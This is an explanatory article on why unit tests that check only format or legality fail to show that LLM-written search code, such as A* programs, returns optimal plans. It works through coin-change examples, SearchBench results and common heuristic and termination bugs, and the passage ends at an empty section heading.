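# Why passing unit tests does not show that LLM-generated search code solves a planning problem correctly

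## Planning problems, search programs and unit tests

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with finding a sequence of actions that leads from a given situation to a desired one, usually while minimizing a measure such as the number of actions. Typical problems are stacking blocks in a required order, routing a lift between floors, and pushing boxes through a warehouse onto marked squares. For decades, people wrote the programs that solve these problems. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now write them too. The model takes a description of the problem and generates code, which an ordinary computer runs to search for a plan.

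Programmers usually check such code with unit tests, each of which runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with an expectation. A program can pass all its unit tests and still return plans that break a rule, miss the goal or are suboptimal. A suboptimal plan is the hardest of these failures to notice, because it still works and looks correct until someone finds a better one.

### What a planning problem consists of

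A planning problem has a set of states, a start state, a set of actions with costs, and one or more goal states. A state is a full description of a situation. An action turns one state into another, and each such step is called a transition. A plan is a sequence of actions that can be applied in order from the start state to reach a goal state, and its cost is the sum of its actions' costs. A planning problem with a particular start and goal is also called an instance.

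As a small example, suppose a cashier has an unlimited supply of coins worth 1, 3 and 4 and must pay a target sum with as few coins as possible. The state is the amount still to pay. The start state is the target and the goal state is 0. Each action hands over one coin and lowers the amount by 1, 3 or 4. Every action has a cost of 1, whatever the coin is worth. The cashier may not hand over a coin worth more than the amount left. Each target is a separate instance of the problem.

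Most planning problems have far too many states to list, so a program describes them with two pieces of code. The successor function takes a state and returns the states reachable from it by one action. The goal test takes a state and returns whether it is a goal state. Cao, Katz and colleagues, in *Automating Thought of Search*, a paper at the 2026 planning conference ICAPS, give exact conditions for both. Write f(s, a) for the state that action a leads to from state s. Then:

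- a successor function is sound if everything it returns for s is a pair ⟨a, f(s, a)⟩ for some real action a, and complete if it returns every such pair;
- a goal test is sound if it returns false for every state that is not a goal, and complete if it returns true for every state that is.

One of the test problems is the 24 Game, where the player combines four numbers by arithmetic until only 24 remains. The state [24, 1] is not a goal, because the 1 is left over. A goal test that accepts it is unsound, and a search that relies on it will stop one step early and report success.

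If both functions are sound, every plan the search finds is a real plan, even if the functions are incomplete. If they are also complete and the search runs out of states, no plan exists. Omitting even one legal transition from the successor function can also rule out the lowest-cost plan, while all the remaining plans are still legal.

### Breadth-first search and A*

Breadth-first search is the simplest algorithm that can use these two functions. It keeps a queue of states and works as follows.

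1. Put the start state in the queue.
2. Take out the state that has waited longest. If the goal test accepts it, return the actions that led to it.
3. Otherwise expand it, which means calling the successor function on it, and add to the queue every successor that has not appeared before. Go back to step 2.

The queue makes the search look at every state one action away from the start before any state two actions away, and so on. The first goal state it takes from the queue is therefore one it reached with the fewest possible actions. For target 6, one coin leads to 5, 3 or 2, and a second coin leads from 3 to 0, so the search returns 3+3.

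A plan with the fewest actions is guaranteed to have the lowest cost only if all actions cost the same. The University of Wisconsin-Madison lecture slides *Informed Search* (2025) list breadth-first search as optimal if each step costs 1. If handing over a 3 cost 5 and the other coins still cost 1, the lowest-cost way to pay 6 would be 4+1+1, at a cost of 3. Breadth-first search would still return 3+3, at a cost of 10.

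*A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* (Hart, Nilsson and Raphael, 1968) introduced A* (pronounced "A-star"), an algorithm that handles unequal costs and can save much work. A* gives each state n a value f(n) = g(n) + h(n), where g(n) is the cost of the cheapest route to n found so far and the heuristic h(n) estimates the remaining cost. The algorithm has four steps.

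1. Mark the start state open and compute its f.
2. Select the open state with the smallest f, and prefer a goal state in a tie.
3. If it is a goal state, stop and return the route to it.
4. Otherwise mark it closed and expand it. Mark each successor open unless it is already closed. If the search has just found a cheaper route to a closed state, open that state again. Go back to step 2.

Hart and colleagues proved that A* returns a lowest-cost plan, whenever a plan exists, if every action costs at least some fixed amount above zero and the heuristic h is admissible. An admissible heuristic never exceeds the true remaining cost. The proof relies on the fact that, at any moment before the search ends, some open state lies on a lowest-cost plan and A* has already found a lowest-cost route to it. Since h does not overestimate, the f of that state is at most the optimal cost. A goal state reached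 by a higher-cost route has a larger f, so A* selects the state on the lowest-cost plan first.

A heuristic that returns 0 everywhere is admissible. With it, A* expands states in order of their cost so far, which is called uniform-cost search. Better estimates let A* expand fewer states. For the coins, a good estimate is the amount left divided by 4, rounded up, since no coin is worth more than 4.

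Admissibility is awkward to check directly, because the true remaining cost of a state depends on all the plans from that state. Consistency, a second property, concerns one transition at a time. A heuristic h is consistent if h(s) ≤ c(a) + h(s′) for every action a that leads from s to s′ at cost c(a), so its value never falls by more than the action costs. Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026) explain in *LeanPlan* why a consistent heuristic that is 0 at every goal state is also admissible. Along any plan from s to a goal, h drops at each step by at most the cost of that step and ends at 0, so h(s) cannot be larger than the cost of the whole plan. However, some admissible heuristics are not consistent.

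The difference matters because many A* programs leave out the last part of step 4 and never reopen a closed state, which saves time and code. An admissible heuristic does not guarantee that these programs find an optimal solution. *Heuristic search*, course slides from the University of California, Irvine (Lathrop, 2019), gives the usual rule that A* is optimal with an admissible heuristic in tree search and with a consistent one in graph search. Tree search keeps no record of visited states, while graph search keeps one and does not expand a state twice.

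A heuristic that overestimates can make A* return a suboptimal answer even on very small instances. Using the amount left as the heuristic, without dividing by 4, gives 3 for state 3, which is one coin from the goal, although the amount left looks like a sensible measure of the remaining distance. From target 6, the three coins lead to states 5, 3 and 2 at a cost of 1 each, with f values of 6, 4 and 3. A* expands state 2, then state 1, and then selects the goal, which it has reached at a cost of 3 with an f value of 3. It returns 4+1+1 while state 3, one coin away from the better answer 3+3, is still open with an f value of 4.

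Researchers have had language models write different parts of a search program. Cao and colleagues had models write the successor function and the goal test, then plugged both into a standard search. Borazjanizadeh, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Labyrinth*, had them write an entire A* program, including the heuristic. In Pereira and colleagues' system, the model writes only the heuristic, along with a proof that it is admissible. The system requires a proof because admissibility must hold in every state of every instance, including instances much larger than any the developer has tried, and tests on examples cannot establish that.

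### Feasible, correct and optimal answers

*Navigating the Labyrinth* also introduced SearchBench, a collection of search puzzles that scores each answer by three criteria. An answer is feasible if it breaks no rule of the problem, correct if it is feasible and reaches the goal, and optimal if it is correct and no other correct answer has a lower cost. For target 6, the payment 5+1 is infeasible because no coin is worth 5. The payment 4+1 is feasible but totals only 5. The payment 4+1+1 is correct, and 3+3 is optimal because it uses the fewest coins.

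Search code can return a correct answer that is not optimal. One SearchBench puzzle gives a list of coins, each with its own tax, and requires a selection that adds up to 229 with the least total tax. GPT-4, the strongest model in the 2024 experiments, wrote A* code for it that returned a correct selection with more tax than necessary. Across the whole benchmark, only about half of GPT-4's correct answers were optimal, even with the best prompting method.

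Feasibility and correctness are properties of a single plan. A program called a plan validator checks them by replaying the plan from the start state, confirming that each action is legal, and seeing where it ends. Optimality also depends on every other plan for the instance, so replaying one plan cannot establish it. There are 9 different sequences of coins that pay 6, 64 that pay 10, and 7,921 that pay 20. One can show that a payment is optimal by going through all the sequences or by proving that no payment uses fewer coins. For example, one coin pays at most 4, so paying 6 takes at least two coins, and 3+3 is optimal.

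A claim that a program is optimal is stronger still. It means that, for every instance, no plan has a lower cost than the one the program returns. A test suite contains a limited number of instances, and it may or may not compare the program's plan for each one with the alternatives.

### The input and the oracle

A test consists of an input for the program and an oracle, which is whatever decides if the output is right. Oracles get less attention than inputs. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, notes that researchers had worked for nearly four decades on generating test inputs automatically, and that none of those advances settles whether the resulting outputs are right.

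In *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011) give a formal account of testing in which the oracle is a distinct component, chosen separately from the inputs. They call oracles "sound" and "complete" in much the same sense as successor functions. An oracle is sound if it accepts only correct results, and complete if it accepts all correct results. They criticise an earlier theory of testing that required an oracle only to accept every correct program, a requirement met even by an oracle that accepts everything and so never finds a fault.

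Staats and colleagues observe that, unless the oracle is sound, passing tests does not show that a program is correct even on the inputs tried. They add that oracles are rarely sound in practice. A common reason is that the oracle checks only part of the program's output.

The unit tests in the SearchBench experiments checked that the code ran, that it returned a list, and that the list's elements had the right data type. Borazjanizadeh and colleagues used these tests to discard broken programs before scoring the answers, and the tests worked well for that. But they accept any plan in the right format, so a list of three integers passes whether or not the integers make up the required sum.

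The test inputs can also be too weak. Even an oracle that checks plans against the exact optimal cost will detect no error if the program happens to be optimal on every instance in the suite. To expose a program that returns suboptimal plans, a suite needs an instance on which the program's plan is suboptimal and an oracle that compares costs for that same instance.

### The coin example in full

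The obvious program for the coin problem is greedy. It repeatedly picks the largest coin that does not exceed the remaining amount, until that amount is zero.

```
def pay(target):
    plan = []
    for coin in (4, 3, 1):
        while target >= coin:
            plan.append(coin)
            target -= coin
    return plan
```

The program searches as if its successor function returned only the state that the largest coin leads to. Such a function is sound but incomplete. Here are the program's payments for the first ten targets, next to the optimal ones.

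| Target | Greedy payment | Coins | Cheapest payment | Coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1+1 | 2 | 1+1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 4+1 | 2 | 4+1 | 2 |
| 6 | 4+1+1 | 3 | 3+3 | 2 |
| 7 | 4+3 | 2 | 4+3 | 2 |
| 8 | 4+4 | 2 | 4+4 | 2 |
| 9 | 4+4+1 | 3 | 4+4+1 | 3 |
| 10 | 4+4+1+1 | 4 | 4+3+3 | 3 |

The greedy program uses exactly one coin too many at 6, 10, 14 and every fourth target after that. Any target can be written as 4q + r, where r is 0, 1, 2 or 3. Since a coin is worth at most 4, any payment needs at least q coins if r is 0 and at least q + 1 otherwise. The greedy program uses q coins if r is 0 and q + 1 if r is 1 or 3, so it is optimal on those targets. If r is 2, it uses q + 2 coins. That is optimal for target 2, but from 6 onwards the payment contains a 4 and two 1s, and replacing those three coins with two 3s saves one coin. The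 A* program that uses the amount left as its heuristic returns the same number of coins as the greedy program on every target, so it fails on the same targets, although its search loop contains no error.

Now suppose that a developer tests the greedy program with four kinds of check, on targets 1 to 5 and then on target 6.

| What the oracle checks | Targets 1 to 5 | Target 6 |
|---|---|---|
| The output is a list of integers | pass | pass |
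| Each coin is a 1, 3 or 4 and never exceeds the amount left | pass | pass |
| The coins add up to the target | pass | pass |
| The number of coins is the lowest possible | pass | fail |

Seven of the eight results are passes. The first three checks would pass however many targets the developer added, because the program always returns legal payments of the right sum. The fourth check is as strong as a check on cost can be, but it passes on targets 1 to 5 and would also pass on 7, 8 and 9. The suite for targets 1 to 5 meets ordinary standards of care, since it uses every coin and runs every line of the program.

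Someone who knew the mathematics of coins would have tested target 6 first. Cai (2008), in *Canonical Coin Systems for Change-Making Problems*, calls a set of coins canonical if the greedy method is optimal for every target, as it is for the American coins of 1, 5, 10 and 25 cents. Cai cites a theorem by Kozen and Zaks that if a set of three coins is not canonical, the smallest target on which the greedy method fails is more than the largest coin plus 1 and less than the sum of the two largest coins. For the coins 1, 3 and 4, that target must be 6, the only whole number between 5 and 7.

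The same theorem shows how large the smallest failing target can be. With coins of 1, 100 and 101, the greedy method is optimal for every target from 1 to 199. At 200 it uses one coin of 101 and ninety-nine coins of 1, for a total of 100 coins, when two coins of 100 would be enough. The program would therefore pass a test suite that compared its answer with the true optimum on each of the first 199 targets.

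For some sets of coins, one test is enough to show that the greedy method is optimal for every target. *Combinatorics of the change-making problem* (Niewiarowska and Adamaszek, 2008) presents a result known as the one-point theorem. It applies when a larger coin b is added to a set of coins for which the greedy method is always optimal. If a is the largest coin in the original set and m is b/a rounded up, the greedy method is optimal for the enlarged set on every target exactly when it is optimal on the single target m × a. For example, if a 4 is added to the coins 1 and 3, the target to check is 6, and the greedy method fails there. If a 5 is added instead, the target is again 6, which the greedy method pays as 5+1. No payment uses fewer coins, so the greedy method is optimal for every target with coins of 1, 3 and 5. This conclusion depends on the theorem, which covers only the greedy method.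 A program that got target 6 right in some other way, for instance from a stored table of answers, would pass the same test, but that would not show that it gets target 7 right.

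## SearchBench: code that passes its tests and misses the cheapest plan

No theorem like the one for greedy coin payments covers the search programs that language models write, so measuring how often these programs pass their tests but miss the lowest-cost plan requires an experiment on many instances with known optimal costs. Borazjanizadeh and colleagues built SearchBench, a set of 1,107 such instances, in 2024 and used it to test GPT-4 and two weaker models.

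### Eleven puzzles with altered rules

The instances belong to 11 problem types in five categories, with about 100 instances per type. Each type is a well-known puzzle or search problem with changed rules, so that a model cannot simply recall a solved example from its training data.

| Category | Problem types | A rule from one of them |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | sliding numbers, sliding letters | The blank square in the letter puzzle moves only diagonally |
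| Subset sum | taxed coins, water jugs | A coin smaller than the one before it must have an even value, and any other coin an odd value |
| Sorting | coloured balls, coloured blocks | Moving a block onto some stacks costs more than onto others |
| Pathfinding | city traffic, trampolines, city graph | The route through the city must visit at least one workshop in every district |
| Under-determined systems | magic square, consecutive grid | One row, one column and one diagonal of the magic square must reach given sums, and the total of all its numbers must be as low as possible |

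An automatic generator produces the instances at graded levels of difficulty, and every instance has a solution. The optimal plans have 4 to 46 actions, with a median of 14. A state can have up to 132 successors in the widest instance, so the number of possible action sequences grows very quickly. Borazjanizadeh and colleagues tried a breadth-first search, which had not finished after 12 hours even on some of the easiest instances.

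To get the optimal costs, they wrote a fast A* program for each problem type, with a heuristic that is provably admissible and consistent. The reference programs solved half of the instances in less than a tenth of a second each, and the slowest took just under ten minutes. The benchmark stores the optimal plan and its cost with each instance. (There are other ways to obtain optimal costs, some of which do not need a separate solver for every problem type.)

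SearchBench first checks that an answer is feasible and correct, then compares its cost with that of the stored plan to decide whether it is optimal. A different plan with the same cost also counts as optimal. *LexiCon* (2025), a later planning benchmark, similarly classifies plans as invalid, suboptimal or optimal.

### Retrying until the tests pass

Asking for a plan directly in text almost never worked. GPT-4 solved fewer than 1% of the instances that way, and 1.4% when the prompt included worked examples. Borazjanizadeh and colleagues therefore compared three ways of asking for a program:

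- Plain code generation asks for a Python program that solves the instance, and gives no examples.
- A* prompting asks for an A* program and includes four worked A* programs for puzzles from other categories, with comments that explain each step.
- Multi-Stage-Multi-Try prompting (MSMT) includes the same four examples, but splits the task in two and retries when a program fails its tests.

MSMT works as follows.

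1. The model writes a program with two main functions. The function `a_star` carries out the search, with the help of a heuristic, and should work for any instance of the problem type. The function `initialize` sets up the start state and the other data of one instance.
2. The program goes through the three unit tests described earlier, which check only that it runs and returns a list whose elements have the right data type.
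3. If the program fails any test, the model generates it again. This continues until a program passes or the allowed number of attempts runs out.
4. For a new instance, the model receives the accepted `a_star` function and writes a new `initialize` function to go with it.
5. The two functions run together, and the benchmark scores the plan they return.

The number of attempts varied a good deal. GPT-4's first program for the water jugs passed, while the consecutive grid took 13 attempts.

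In the water-jug puzzle, the player brings a row of buckets to given levels by adding or removing whole jugs of water, in as few actions as possible. GPT-4's program passes the tests because it runs and returns a list of actions in the right format. But its heuristic adds up the litres still missing from the buckets, when it should estimate the number of actions left. On one of the harder instances, the four buckets need 219, 240, 312 and 411 litres, so the heuristic gives 1,182 for the start state, although a single action can add 139 litres. This overestimates the number of actions needed, as using the amount left does in the coin example. The program returned a correct plan for that instance, but a plan with fewer actions exists.

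The three tests do catch many other failures. Borazjanizadeh and colleagues sorted the cases where GPT-4's code gave no feasible plan into six kinds: the program did not compile, the code was incomplete, the output had the wrong type, the program returned nothing, it ran past the time limit (2,200 to 3,200 seconds, depending on the puzzle), or it returned a plan that broke a rule. All except the last fail at least one test.

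### What GPT-4 scored

With plain code generation, fewer than 20% of GPT-4's programs returned a feasible plan, and 11.7% returned a correct one. A* prompting raised the correct rate by about 5 percentage points, to roughly 17%. With MSMT, the correct rate rose to 57.1% and the optimal rate to 28.6%.

Every optimal answer is also correct, so one can subtract the second rate from the first. The difference, 28.5% of all instances, is the share for which GPT-4's code returned a working plan that cost more than necessary. Converting the rates back into instances gives approximately these numbers:

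| Result with MSMT | Share of instances | Instances out of 1,107 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and optimal | 28.6% | 317 |
| Correct but not optimal | 28.5% | 315 |
| Not correct | 42.9% | 475 |

Dividing 28.6 by 57.1 gives 0.50, so about half of the correct answers were optimal. If someone had checked only that each plan was legal and reached the goal, about half of the plans they accepted would have been suboptimal.

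GPT-4 eventually produced a search program that passed its unit tests for each of the 11 problem types, but these programs gave an optimal answer on fewer than 30% of instances. Some of the failures may come from the `initialize` functions, which the model wrote after the search function had passed.

The figures are also less precise than they would be with 1,107 independent instances. A single `a_star` function serves a whole problem type, so the results for GPT-4 depend on only 11 search functions. One bad heuristic can produce suboptimal answers on about 100 instances, or 9% of the benchmark, and a luckier attempt at the same function could have raised the optimal rate by as much. The gap between correct and optimal answers is large enough that it is almost certainly real, but another run might well give a ratio noticeably different from one half.

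### Depth-first search on the pathfinding problems

A* prompting did better than plain code generation on most problem types, with pathfinding the exception. When GPT-4 was free to choose an algorithm there, it mainly wrote a depth-first search, which follows one route as far as it can and backs up only when stuck. The resulting code had high feasible and correct rates but a lower optimal rate.

The reason is that depth-first search stops at the first route it finds. Take a small map where S is the start, G is the goal and each move to a neighbouring square costs 1:

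```
S . G
. . .
```

Suppose the program tries the directions in the order up, down, right, left, and does not revisit a square. From S it cannot go up, so it goes down. It cannot go back up or further down, so it goes right. It can now go up, to the middle square of the top row, and then right to G. The program returns the plan down, right, up, right, which costs 4. The optimal plan is right, right, which costs 2.

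Every move in the longer plan is legal, and the last one ends at the goal. If the program returns the squares as a list of coordinate pairs, it also passes all three unit tests in MSMT. If it happened to try moving right before moving down, it would find the optimal route on this map, so even a test that compared costs could miss the problem.

Borazjanizadeh and colleagues suggest that A* prompting did worse on these problems because A* is harder to write. The program needs a priority queue, a record of costs and a suitable heuristic, any of which the model can get wrong. A depth-first search is short, and GPT-4 could usually get it to run properly. Ranking the two methods by correct answers alone would therefore favour an algorithm that doesn't guarantee the cheapest plan. Once retrying had removed many of the broken A* programs, MSMT had the best results on every problem type, including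 pathfinding.

### Better programs or better selection

The rise from 17% to 57.1% is probably due in part to testing. Borazjanizadeh and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to the unit tests, which let them pick a better program from several attempts. But MSMT also allows more attempts than A* prompting, separates the search from the instance's data, and reuses an accepted search function on later instances. The main comparison changes all of these together, so it cannot isolate the effect of each.

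Retrying also raises the success rate without making the model's programs any better. If three programs in ten pass the tests and 57% of those give correct plans, a single attempt succeeds 17% of the time, and retrying until one passes succeeds 57% of the time. These numbers are only illustrative, since the paper's main results do not include the pass rate per attempt, but selection alone could produce an increase of this size. Testing A* prompting with retries but without the split into two functions would have helped to separate the effect of retrying from that of the split.

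The experiment strongly supports a narrower conclusion, that passing these three tests does not show that a program finds optimal plans. Programs that had passed them returned several hundred correct plans that were not optimal, and the reference solver had found a lower-cost plan each time. This conclusion holds whether the programs passed on the first attempt or the thirteenth.

None of the three tests checked the plan's cost. If the developers had compared each plan with the optimum on even a few small instances, they might have rejected the water-jug program and others like it. Borazjanizadeh and colleagues mention that the tests could be extended, but their results don't show how many suboptimal programs a better suite would have caught. They did examine 50 suboptimal A* programs by hand to find the errors, but those programs came from A* prompting rather than MSMT.

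The models are also old. The 2024 experiments used GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Code Llama, and the rates given here describe those models, although Borazjanizadeh and colleagues published the paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. Code Llama improved only in feasibility under MSMT because it still had trouble following the instructions.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer models are much better at programming, but studies of related problems still find a gap between feasible answers and optimal ones. *Large Language Models as End-to-end Combinatorial Optimization Solvers* (2025) reports that a method in which models write heuristic search code found feasible solutions for most instances, but their quality was limited. The gap can be even wider when a model answers directly instead of writing a program. In *ConstraintBench* (2026), six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, gave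 feasible answers to an average of 85% of the problems about where to place facilities, but none of those answers was optimal.

*VERAS* (October 2026) uses 107 tasks to evaluate systems that write optimization programs. It scores feasibility and solution quality separately because a program that runs successfully may still break a constraint or return a poor solution.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) ran the closest recent equivalent to the SearchBench experiment in *Formalize, Don't Optimize*. They had GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 write programs for 100 problems in areas such as scheduling, packing and routing. Of these, 42 require an optimal solution and the other 58 require only one that satisfies all the constraints. The benchmark has 4,577 instances, and the main results cover the 2,565 that a reference solver could finish within 256 seconds.

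As in MSMT, the model had several chances to produce a working program. The program first had to run on a small instance and return output in the right format, with values in the permitted ranges. It then had to finish a harder instance within 30 seconds. If it failed either check, the model received the error message and its previous code, and could revise the program up to four times. Neither check tested whether the answer was right. Wang and colleagues tested this afterwards, with a verifier that accepts an answer to an optimization problem only if it is optimal.

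The models wrote some programs in plain Python, designing the whole search themselves. In others, they used Python to define the variables and constraints for OR-Tools, an existing package whose solver did the search. The table gives the results when the prompt asked only for a correct program.

| Model | Plain Python: instances with an answer | Plain Python: instances with an accepted answer | Plain Python: share of answers accepted | OR-Tools: share of answers accepted |
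|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 78.1% | 63.4% | 81.2% | 89.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.8% | 60.6% | 85.6% | 87.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.8% | 29.1% | 60.9% | 83.9% |

GPT-5.3-Codex's plain Python programs returned an answer in the right format on 78.1% of the instances. The verifier rejected almost one in five of those answers, which is 14.7% of all instances. Some of the rejected answers break a constraint, so the share of feasible but suboptimal answers is at most 14.7%, compared with 28.5% for GPT-4 on SearchBench. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the puzzles and time limits differ and more than half of the newer benchmark's problems have no cost to minimize, so answers to them cannot be suboptimal. The share of suboptimal answers on the optimization problems alone could be considerably higher.

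In the same study, revising plain Python programs raised the rate of accepted answers by only 1.5 percentage points over the first version that worked on the small instance, and nearly all of that gain came from fixing crashes and format errors. This fits the view that format tests are useful mainly for removing broken programs. However, the models here received feedback on what had gone wrong, while MSMT just generated a new program.

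All three models produced suboptimal answers in plain Python, where the programs often used an approximate method and returned the best solution they had found. The models almost never did so with OR-Tools, because its solver either proves that a solution is optimal or runs out of time. Wang and colleagues examined 750 wrong answers from the OR-Tools programs by hand and traced every one to a mistranslation of the problem. In 38% of these cases, the model had left out one or two of the constraints in a long description, so the solver solved a different problem from the one described.

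## Coding errors that produce valid but costlier plans

A search program has a successor function, a goal test, a heuristic, a record of visited states, a running total of costs and a rule for when to stop. A mistake in any of these can make the program return plans that are legal and reach the goal but cost more than necessary. Two small graphs are enough to work through most of these mistakes by hand. In the graphs, letters are states, arrows are actions and numbers are action costs.

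```
Graph 1                     Graph 2

S --1--> A --1--> G         S --1--> B --1--> C --3--> G
S -------3------> G         S -------3------> C
```

In graph 1, the optimal plan goes through A and costs 2. In graph 2, it goes through B and C and costs 5.

### A heuristic that overestimates

Suppose the heuristic gives 5 for A in graph 1 and 0 for every other state. The true remaining cost from A is 1. A* expands S, which opens A with f = 1 + 5 = 6 and G with f = 3 + 0 = 3. It then selects G and returns the direct plan, which has a cost of 3, while A is still open.

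A test can reveal this error only if the direct action costs more than 2 and at most 6. If it costs 2 or less, the direct plan is optimal, so returning it is correct. If it costs more than 6, A* expands A before G and finds the optimal plan, which costs 2. A test with a direct action of cost 10 would therefore pass, even if it compared the answer with the exact optimum.

If the heuristic never exceeds the true remaining cost by more than d, any plan A* returns costs at most d more than an optimal plan. This is because some open state on an optimal plan always has an f of at most the optimal cost plus d. In graph 1, d is 4.

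A small overestimate in a heuristic can be harmless, as one of GPT-4's SearchBench programs shows. For each problem type, Borazjanizadeh and colleagues print a program that passed the unit tests. In the program for the letter puzzle, where the blank square swaps places with a diagonal neighbour, the heuristic counts every square with the wrong content, including the blank. One move before the goal, two squares are wrong, so the heuristic gives 2 instead of 1, although the code comments describe it as admissible. It never overestimates by more than 1, so a plan could be at most one move too long. But every move takes the blank to the row above or below, so the plans for a given instance all have an even number of moves or all have an odd number, and none can be exactly one move too long. The heuristic therefore never leads to a suboptimal plan, and comparing plan lengths would not reveal the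 mistake.

Other heuristics in the same set are less accurate. In the trampoline puzzle, the program uses the Manhattan distance to the target (horizontal plus vertical distance), which counts a single diagonal jump as two moves. In the coloured balls puzzle, the program counts the misplaced balls in a tube once for every ball in that tube. If a tube holds five balls and only the top one is misplaced, the heuristic gives 5 when one move may be enough. Both programs returned valid but suboptimal plans on harder instances.

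Later models have made the same mistake. In *Assessing LLM code generation quality through path planning tasks*, Chen, Su and Cummings (2025) asked six models to write Dijkstra's algorithm, a form of uniform-cost search, for a 20 × 20 grid with obstacles and diagonal moves. Mistral and Gemini added the Manhattan distance as a heuristic, and their programs did not find the shortest paths. This heuristic can overestimate the remaining distance, because a diagonal move has length √2, or about 1.41, but can reduce the Manhattan distance by 2. Chen and colleagues give the less precise explanation that a heuristic is only an estimate.

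In that experiment, Chen and colleagues asked for "a path", though Dijkstra's algorithm is meant to find the shortest one. When they asked for "the shortest path" instead, five of the six models wrote programs that found it on all three test maps. Gemini's program crashed on the hardest map.

An LLM may write an inadmissible heuristic even when the prompt explicitly asks for an admissible one. In *Can Vibe Coding Beat Graduate CS Students?*, Danassis and Goel (2025) had four models write an A* program that plans deliveries, and the prompt stressed several times that the heuristic must be admissible. Only GPT-5 provided an admissible heuristic on the first attempt, while Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepThink R1 failed to. One Claude program did start with an admissible heuristic, but its plans were not optimal for some other reason. When asked to fix the bugs without being told what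 they were, Claude replaced the heuristic with an inadmissible one.

These models are no longer current. In October 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote admissible heuristics for all 13 planning domains in Pereira and colleagues' experiments, although it could use feedback from a proof checker.

A test that checks the program's plans can expose a heuristic's overestimate only if the optimal plan passes through an overestimated state and a slightly costlier plan avoids it. It is often easier to call the heuristic directly on states one or two actions from the goal, where a person can work out the remaining cost by hand.

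### Stopping too early

A* may stop only when it selects a goal state for expansion, but some programs stop as soon as they generate one. On graph 1, with a heuristic of 0 everywhere, expanding S generates A at a cost of 1 and G at a cost of 3. The faulty program then stops and returns the direct plan. A correct program expands A next, reaches G at a cost of 2 and returns that plan.

The same shortcut is correct in breadth-first search when all actions cost the same, because the first path the search generates to the goal is then a shortest one. *Common Misconceptions Concerning Heuristic Search* (Holte, 2010) gives an example in which the start has many successors, each leading directly to the goal. Breadth-first search can stop after expanding two states, while A* with a heuristic of 0 expands all the successors before it stops.

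A* with this error also usually returns an optimal plan when all actions cost the same. Let C be the optimal cost and suppose the heuristic is admissible. Every state n that A* expands before reaching the goal has g(n) + h(n) ≤ C. If the program stops when it generates the goal from n with an action of cost c, its plan costs g(n) + c, which is at most C + c − h(n). If every action costs 1 and the heuristic is at least 1 in every state except the goal, this bound is at most C, so the plan is optimal.

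In six of the eleven SearchBench problem types, every action costs 1. With a heuristic like the one just described, no number of tests on those puzzles would reveal that a program stops too early. To catch this error, a test needs unequal action costs, with a high-cost action that leads straight to the goal and a route that takes more steps but has a lower total cost. Graph 1 is the smallest example.

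Bidirectional search can stop too early even when every action costs the same. It runs one search forward from the start and another backward from the goal, and programmers often assume that it can stop when the two meet. Suppose two routes lead to the goal, S–P–Q–R–G and S–T–U–G, and each action costs 1. Expanding S opens P and T, and expanding G backward opens R and U. If the program expands P and R next, both searches reach Q. A program that stops there returns the route with four actions, although the other has three. Holte shows that in bidirectional breadth-first search the first meeting point gives a plan at most one action too long. To catch this error, a test would have to compare the plan's length with the shortest possible length, on an instance where the program happens to explore the longer route first.

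### Ignoring a cheaper route to a known state

An A* program that never reopens an expanded state, even after finding a cheaper route to it, needs a consistent heuristic. Graph 2 shows how it can fail without one. The heuristic in this example is 4 at B and 0 at the other states. It is admissible because the remaining cost from B is 4. But it is inconsistent because it falls by 4 from B to C, while the action costs only 1. A* proceeds as follows.

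| Step | Expanded state | Open states afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | C with f = 3 + 0 = 3, B with f = 1 + 4 = 5 |
| 2 | C | B with f = 5, G with f = 6 + 0 = 6 |
| 3 | B, which gives a route to C of cost 2 instead of 3 | G with f = 6, and C with f = 2 if the program reopens it |

A correct program now expands C a second time, lowers the cost of reaching G to 5 and returns the optimal plan. A program without reopening ignores the new route to C, selects G and returns S–C–G at a cost of 6.

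Valenzano, Sturtevant and Schaeffer proved in *Worst-Case Solution Quality Analysis When Not Re-Expanding Nodes in Best-First Search* that this loss is at most the sum of one amount for each action on an optimal plan: the decrease in the heuristic across the action minus the action's cost, or 0 if that difference is negative. In graph 2, the sum is 4 − 1 = 3, and the actual loss is 1. With a consistent heuristic, the sum is 0, so leaving out reopening does not make the plan costlier.

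Programmers have a reason to leave out reopening, which can greatly increase the number of expansions. Valenzano and colleagues ran searches on 35,360 pathfinding problems with the heuristic multiplied by 10, a common way to find a plan quickly when it need not be optimal. Repeated expansions made up 91% of the work, and turning off reopening reduced the total number of expansions by about 90%. Leaving out reopening becomes an error when a program uses an inconsistent heuristic and should return optimal plans.

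Some programs record the cheaper route to C and the fact that it comes from B, but do not expand C again. On graph 2, this happens to produce the optimal plan, because the program traces the route back from G through C and B, although its stored cost for G is still 6. But if there is also a direct action from S to G that costs 5.5, the program selects it over the route with the outdated stored cost of 6 and returns a suboptimal plan.

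A similar mistake is to copy a rule from breadth-first search, which can ignore any successor that has appeared before. A program that applies this rule to unequal costs fails on graph 1, even with a heuristic of 0. It records G at a cost of 3 when it expands S, then ignores the lower-cost route to G that it finds through A.

GPT-4's printed programs avoid both mistakes. They put a state back in the queue whenever they find a lower-cost path to it, as the worked examples in the prompt do. The A* program in LeanPlan also reopens states, and it checks for the goal only when it expands a state.

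A test for missing reopening has to include a state, such as C, that the search first reaches by a suboptimal route. It must also use the program's own heuristic. If the tester replaces the heuristic with 0 to simplify the test, the faulty program still returns the right answer on graph 2, because a heuristic of 0 is consistent.

### Missing actions and missing goals

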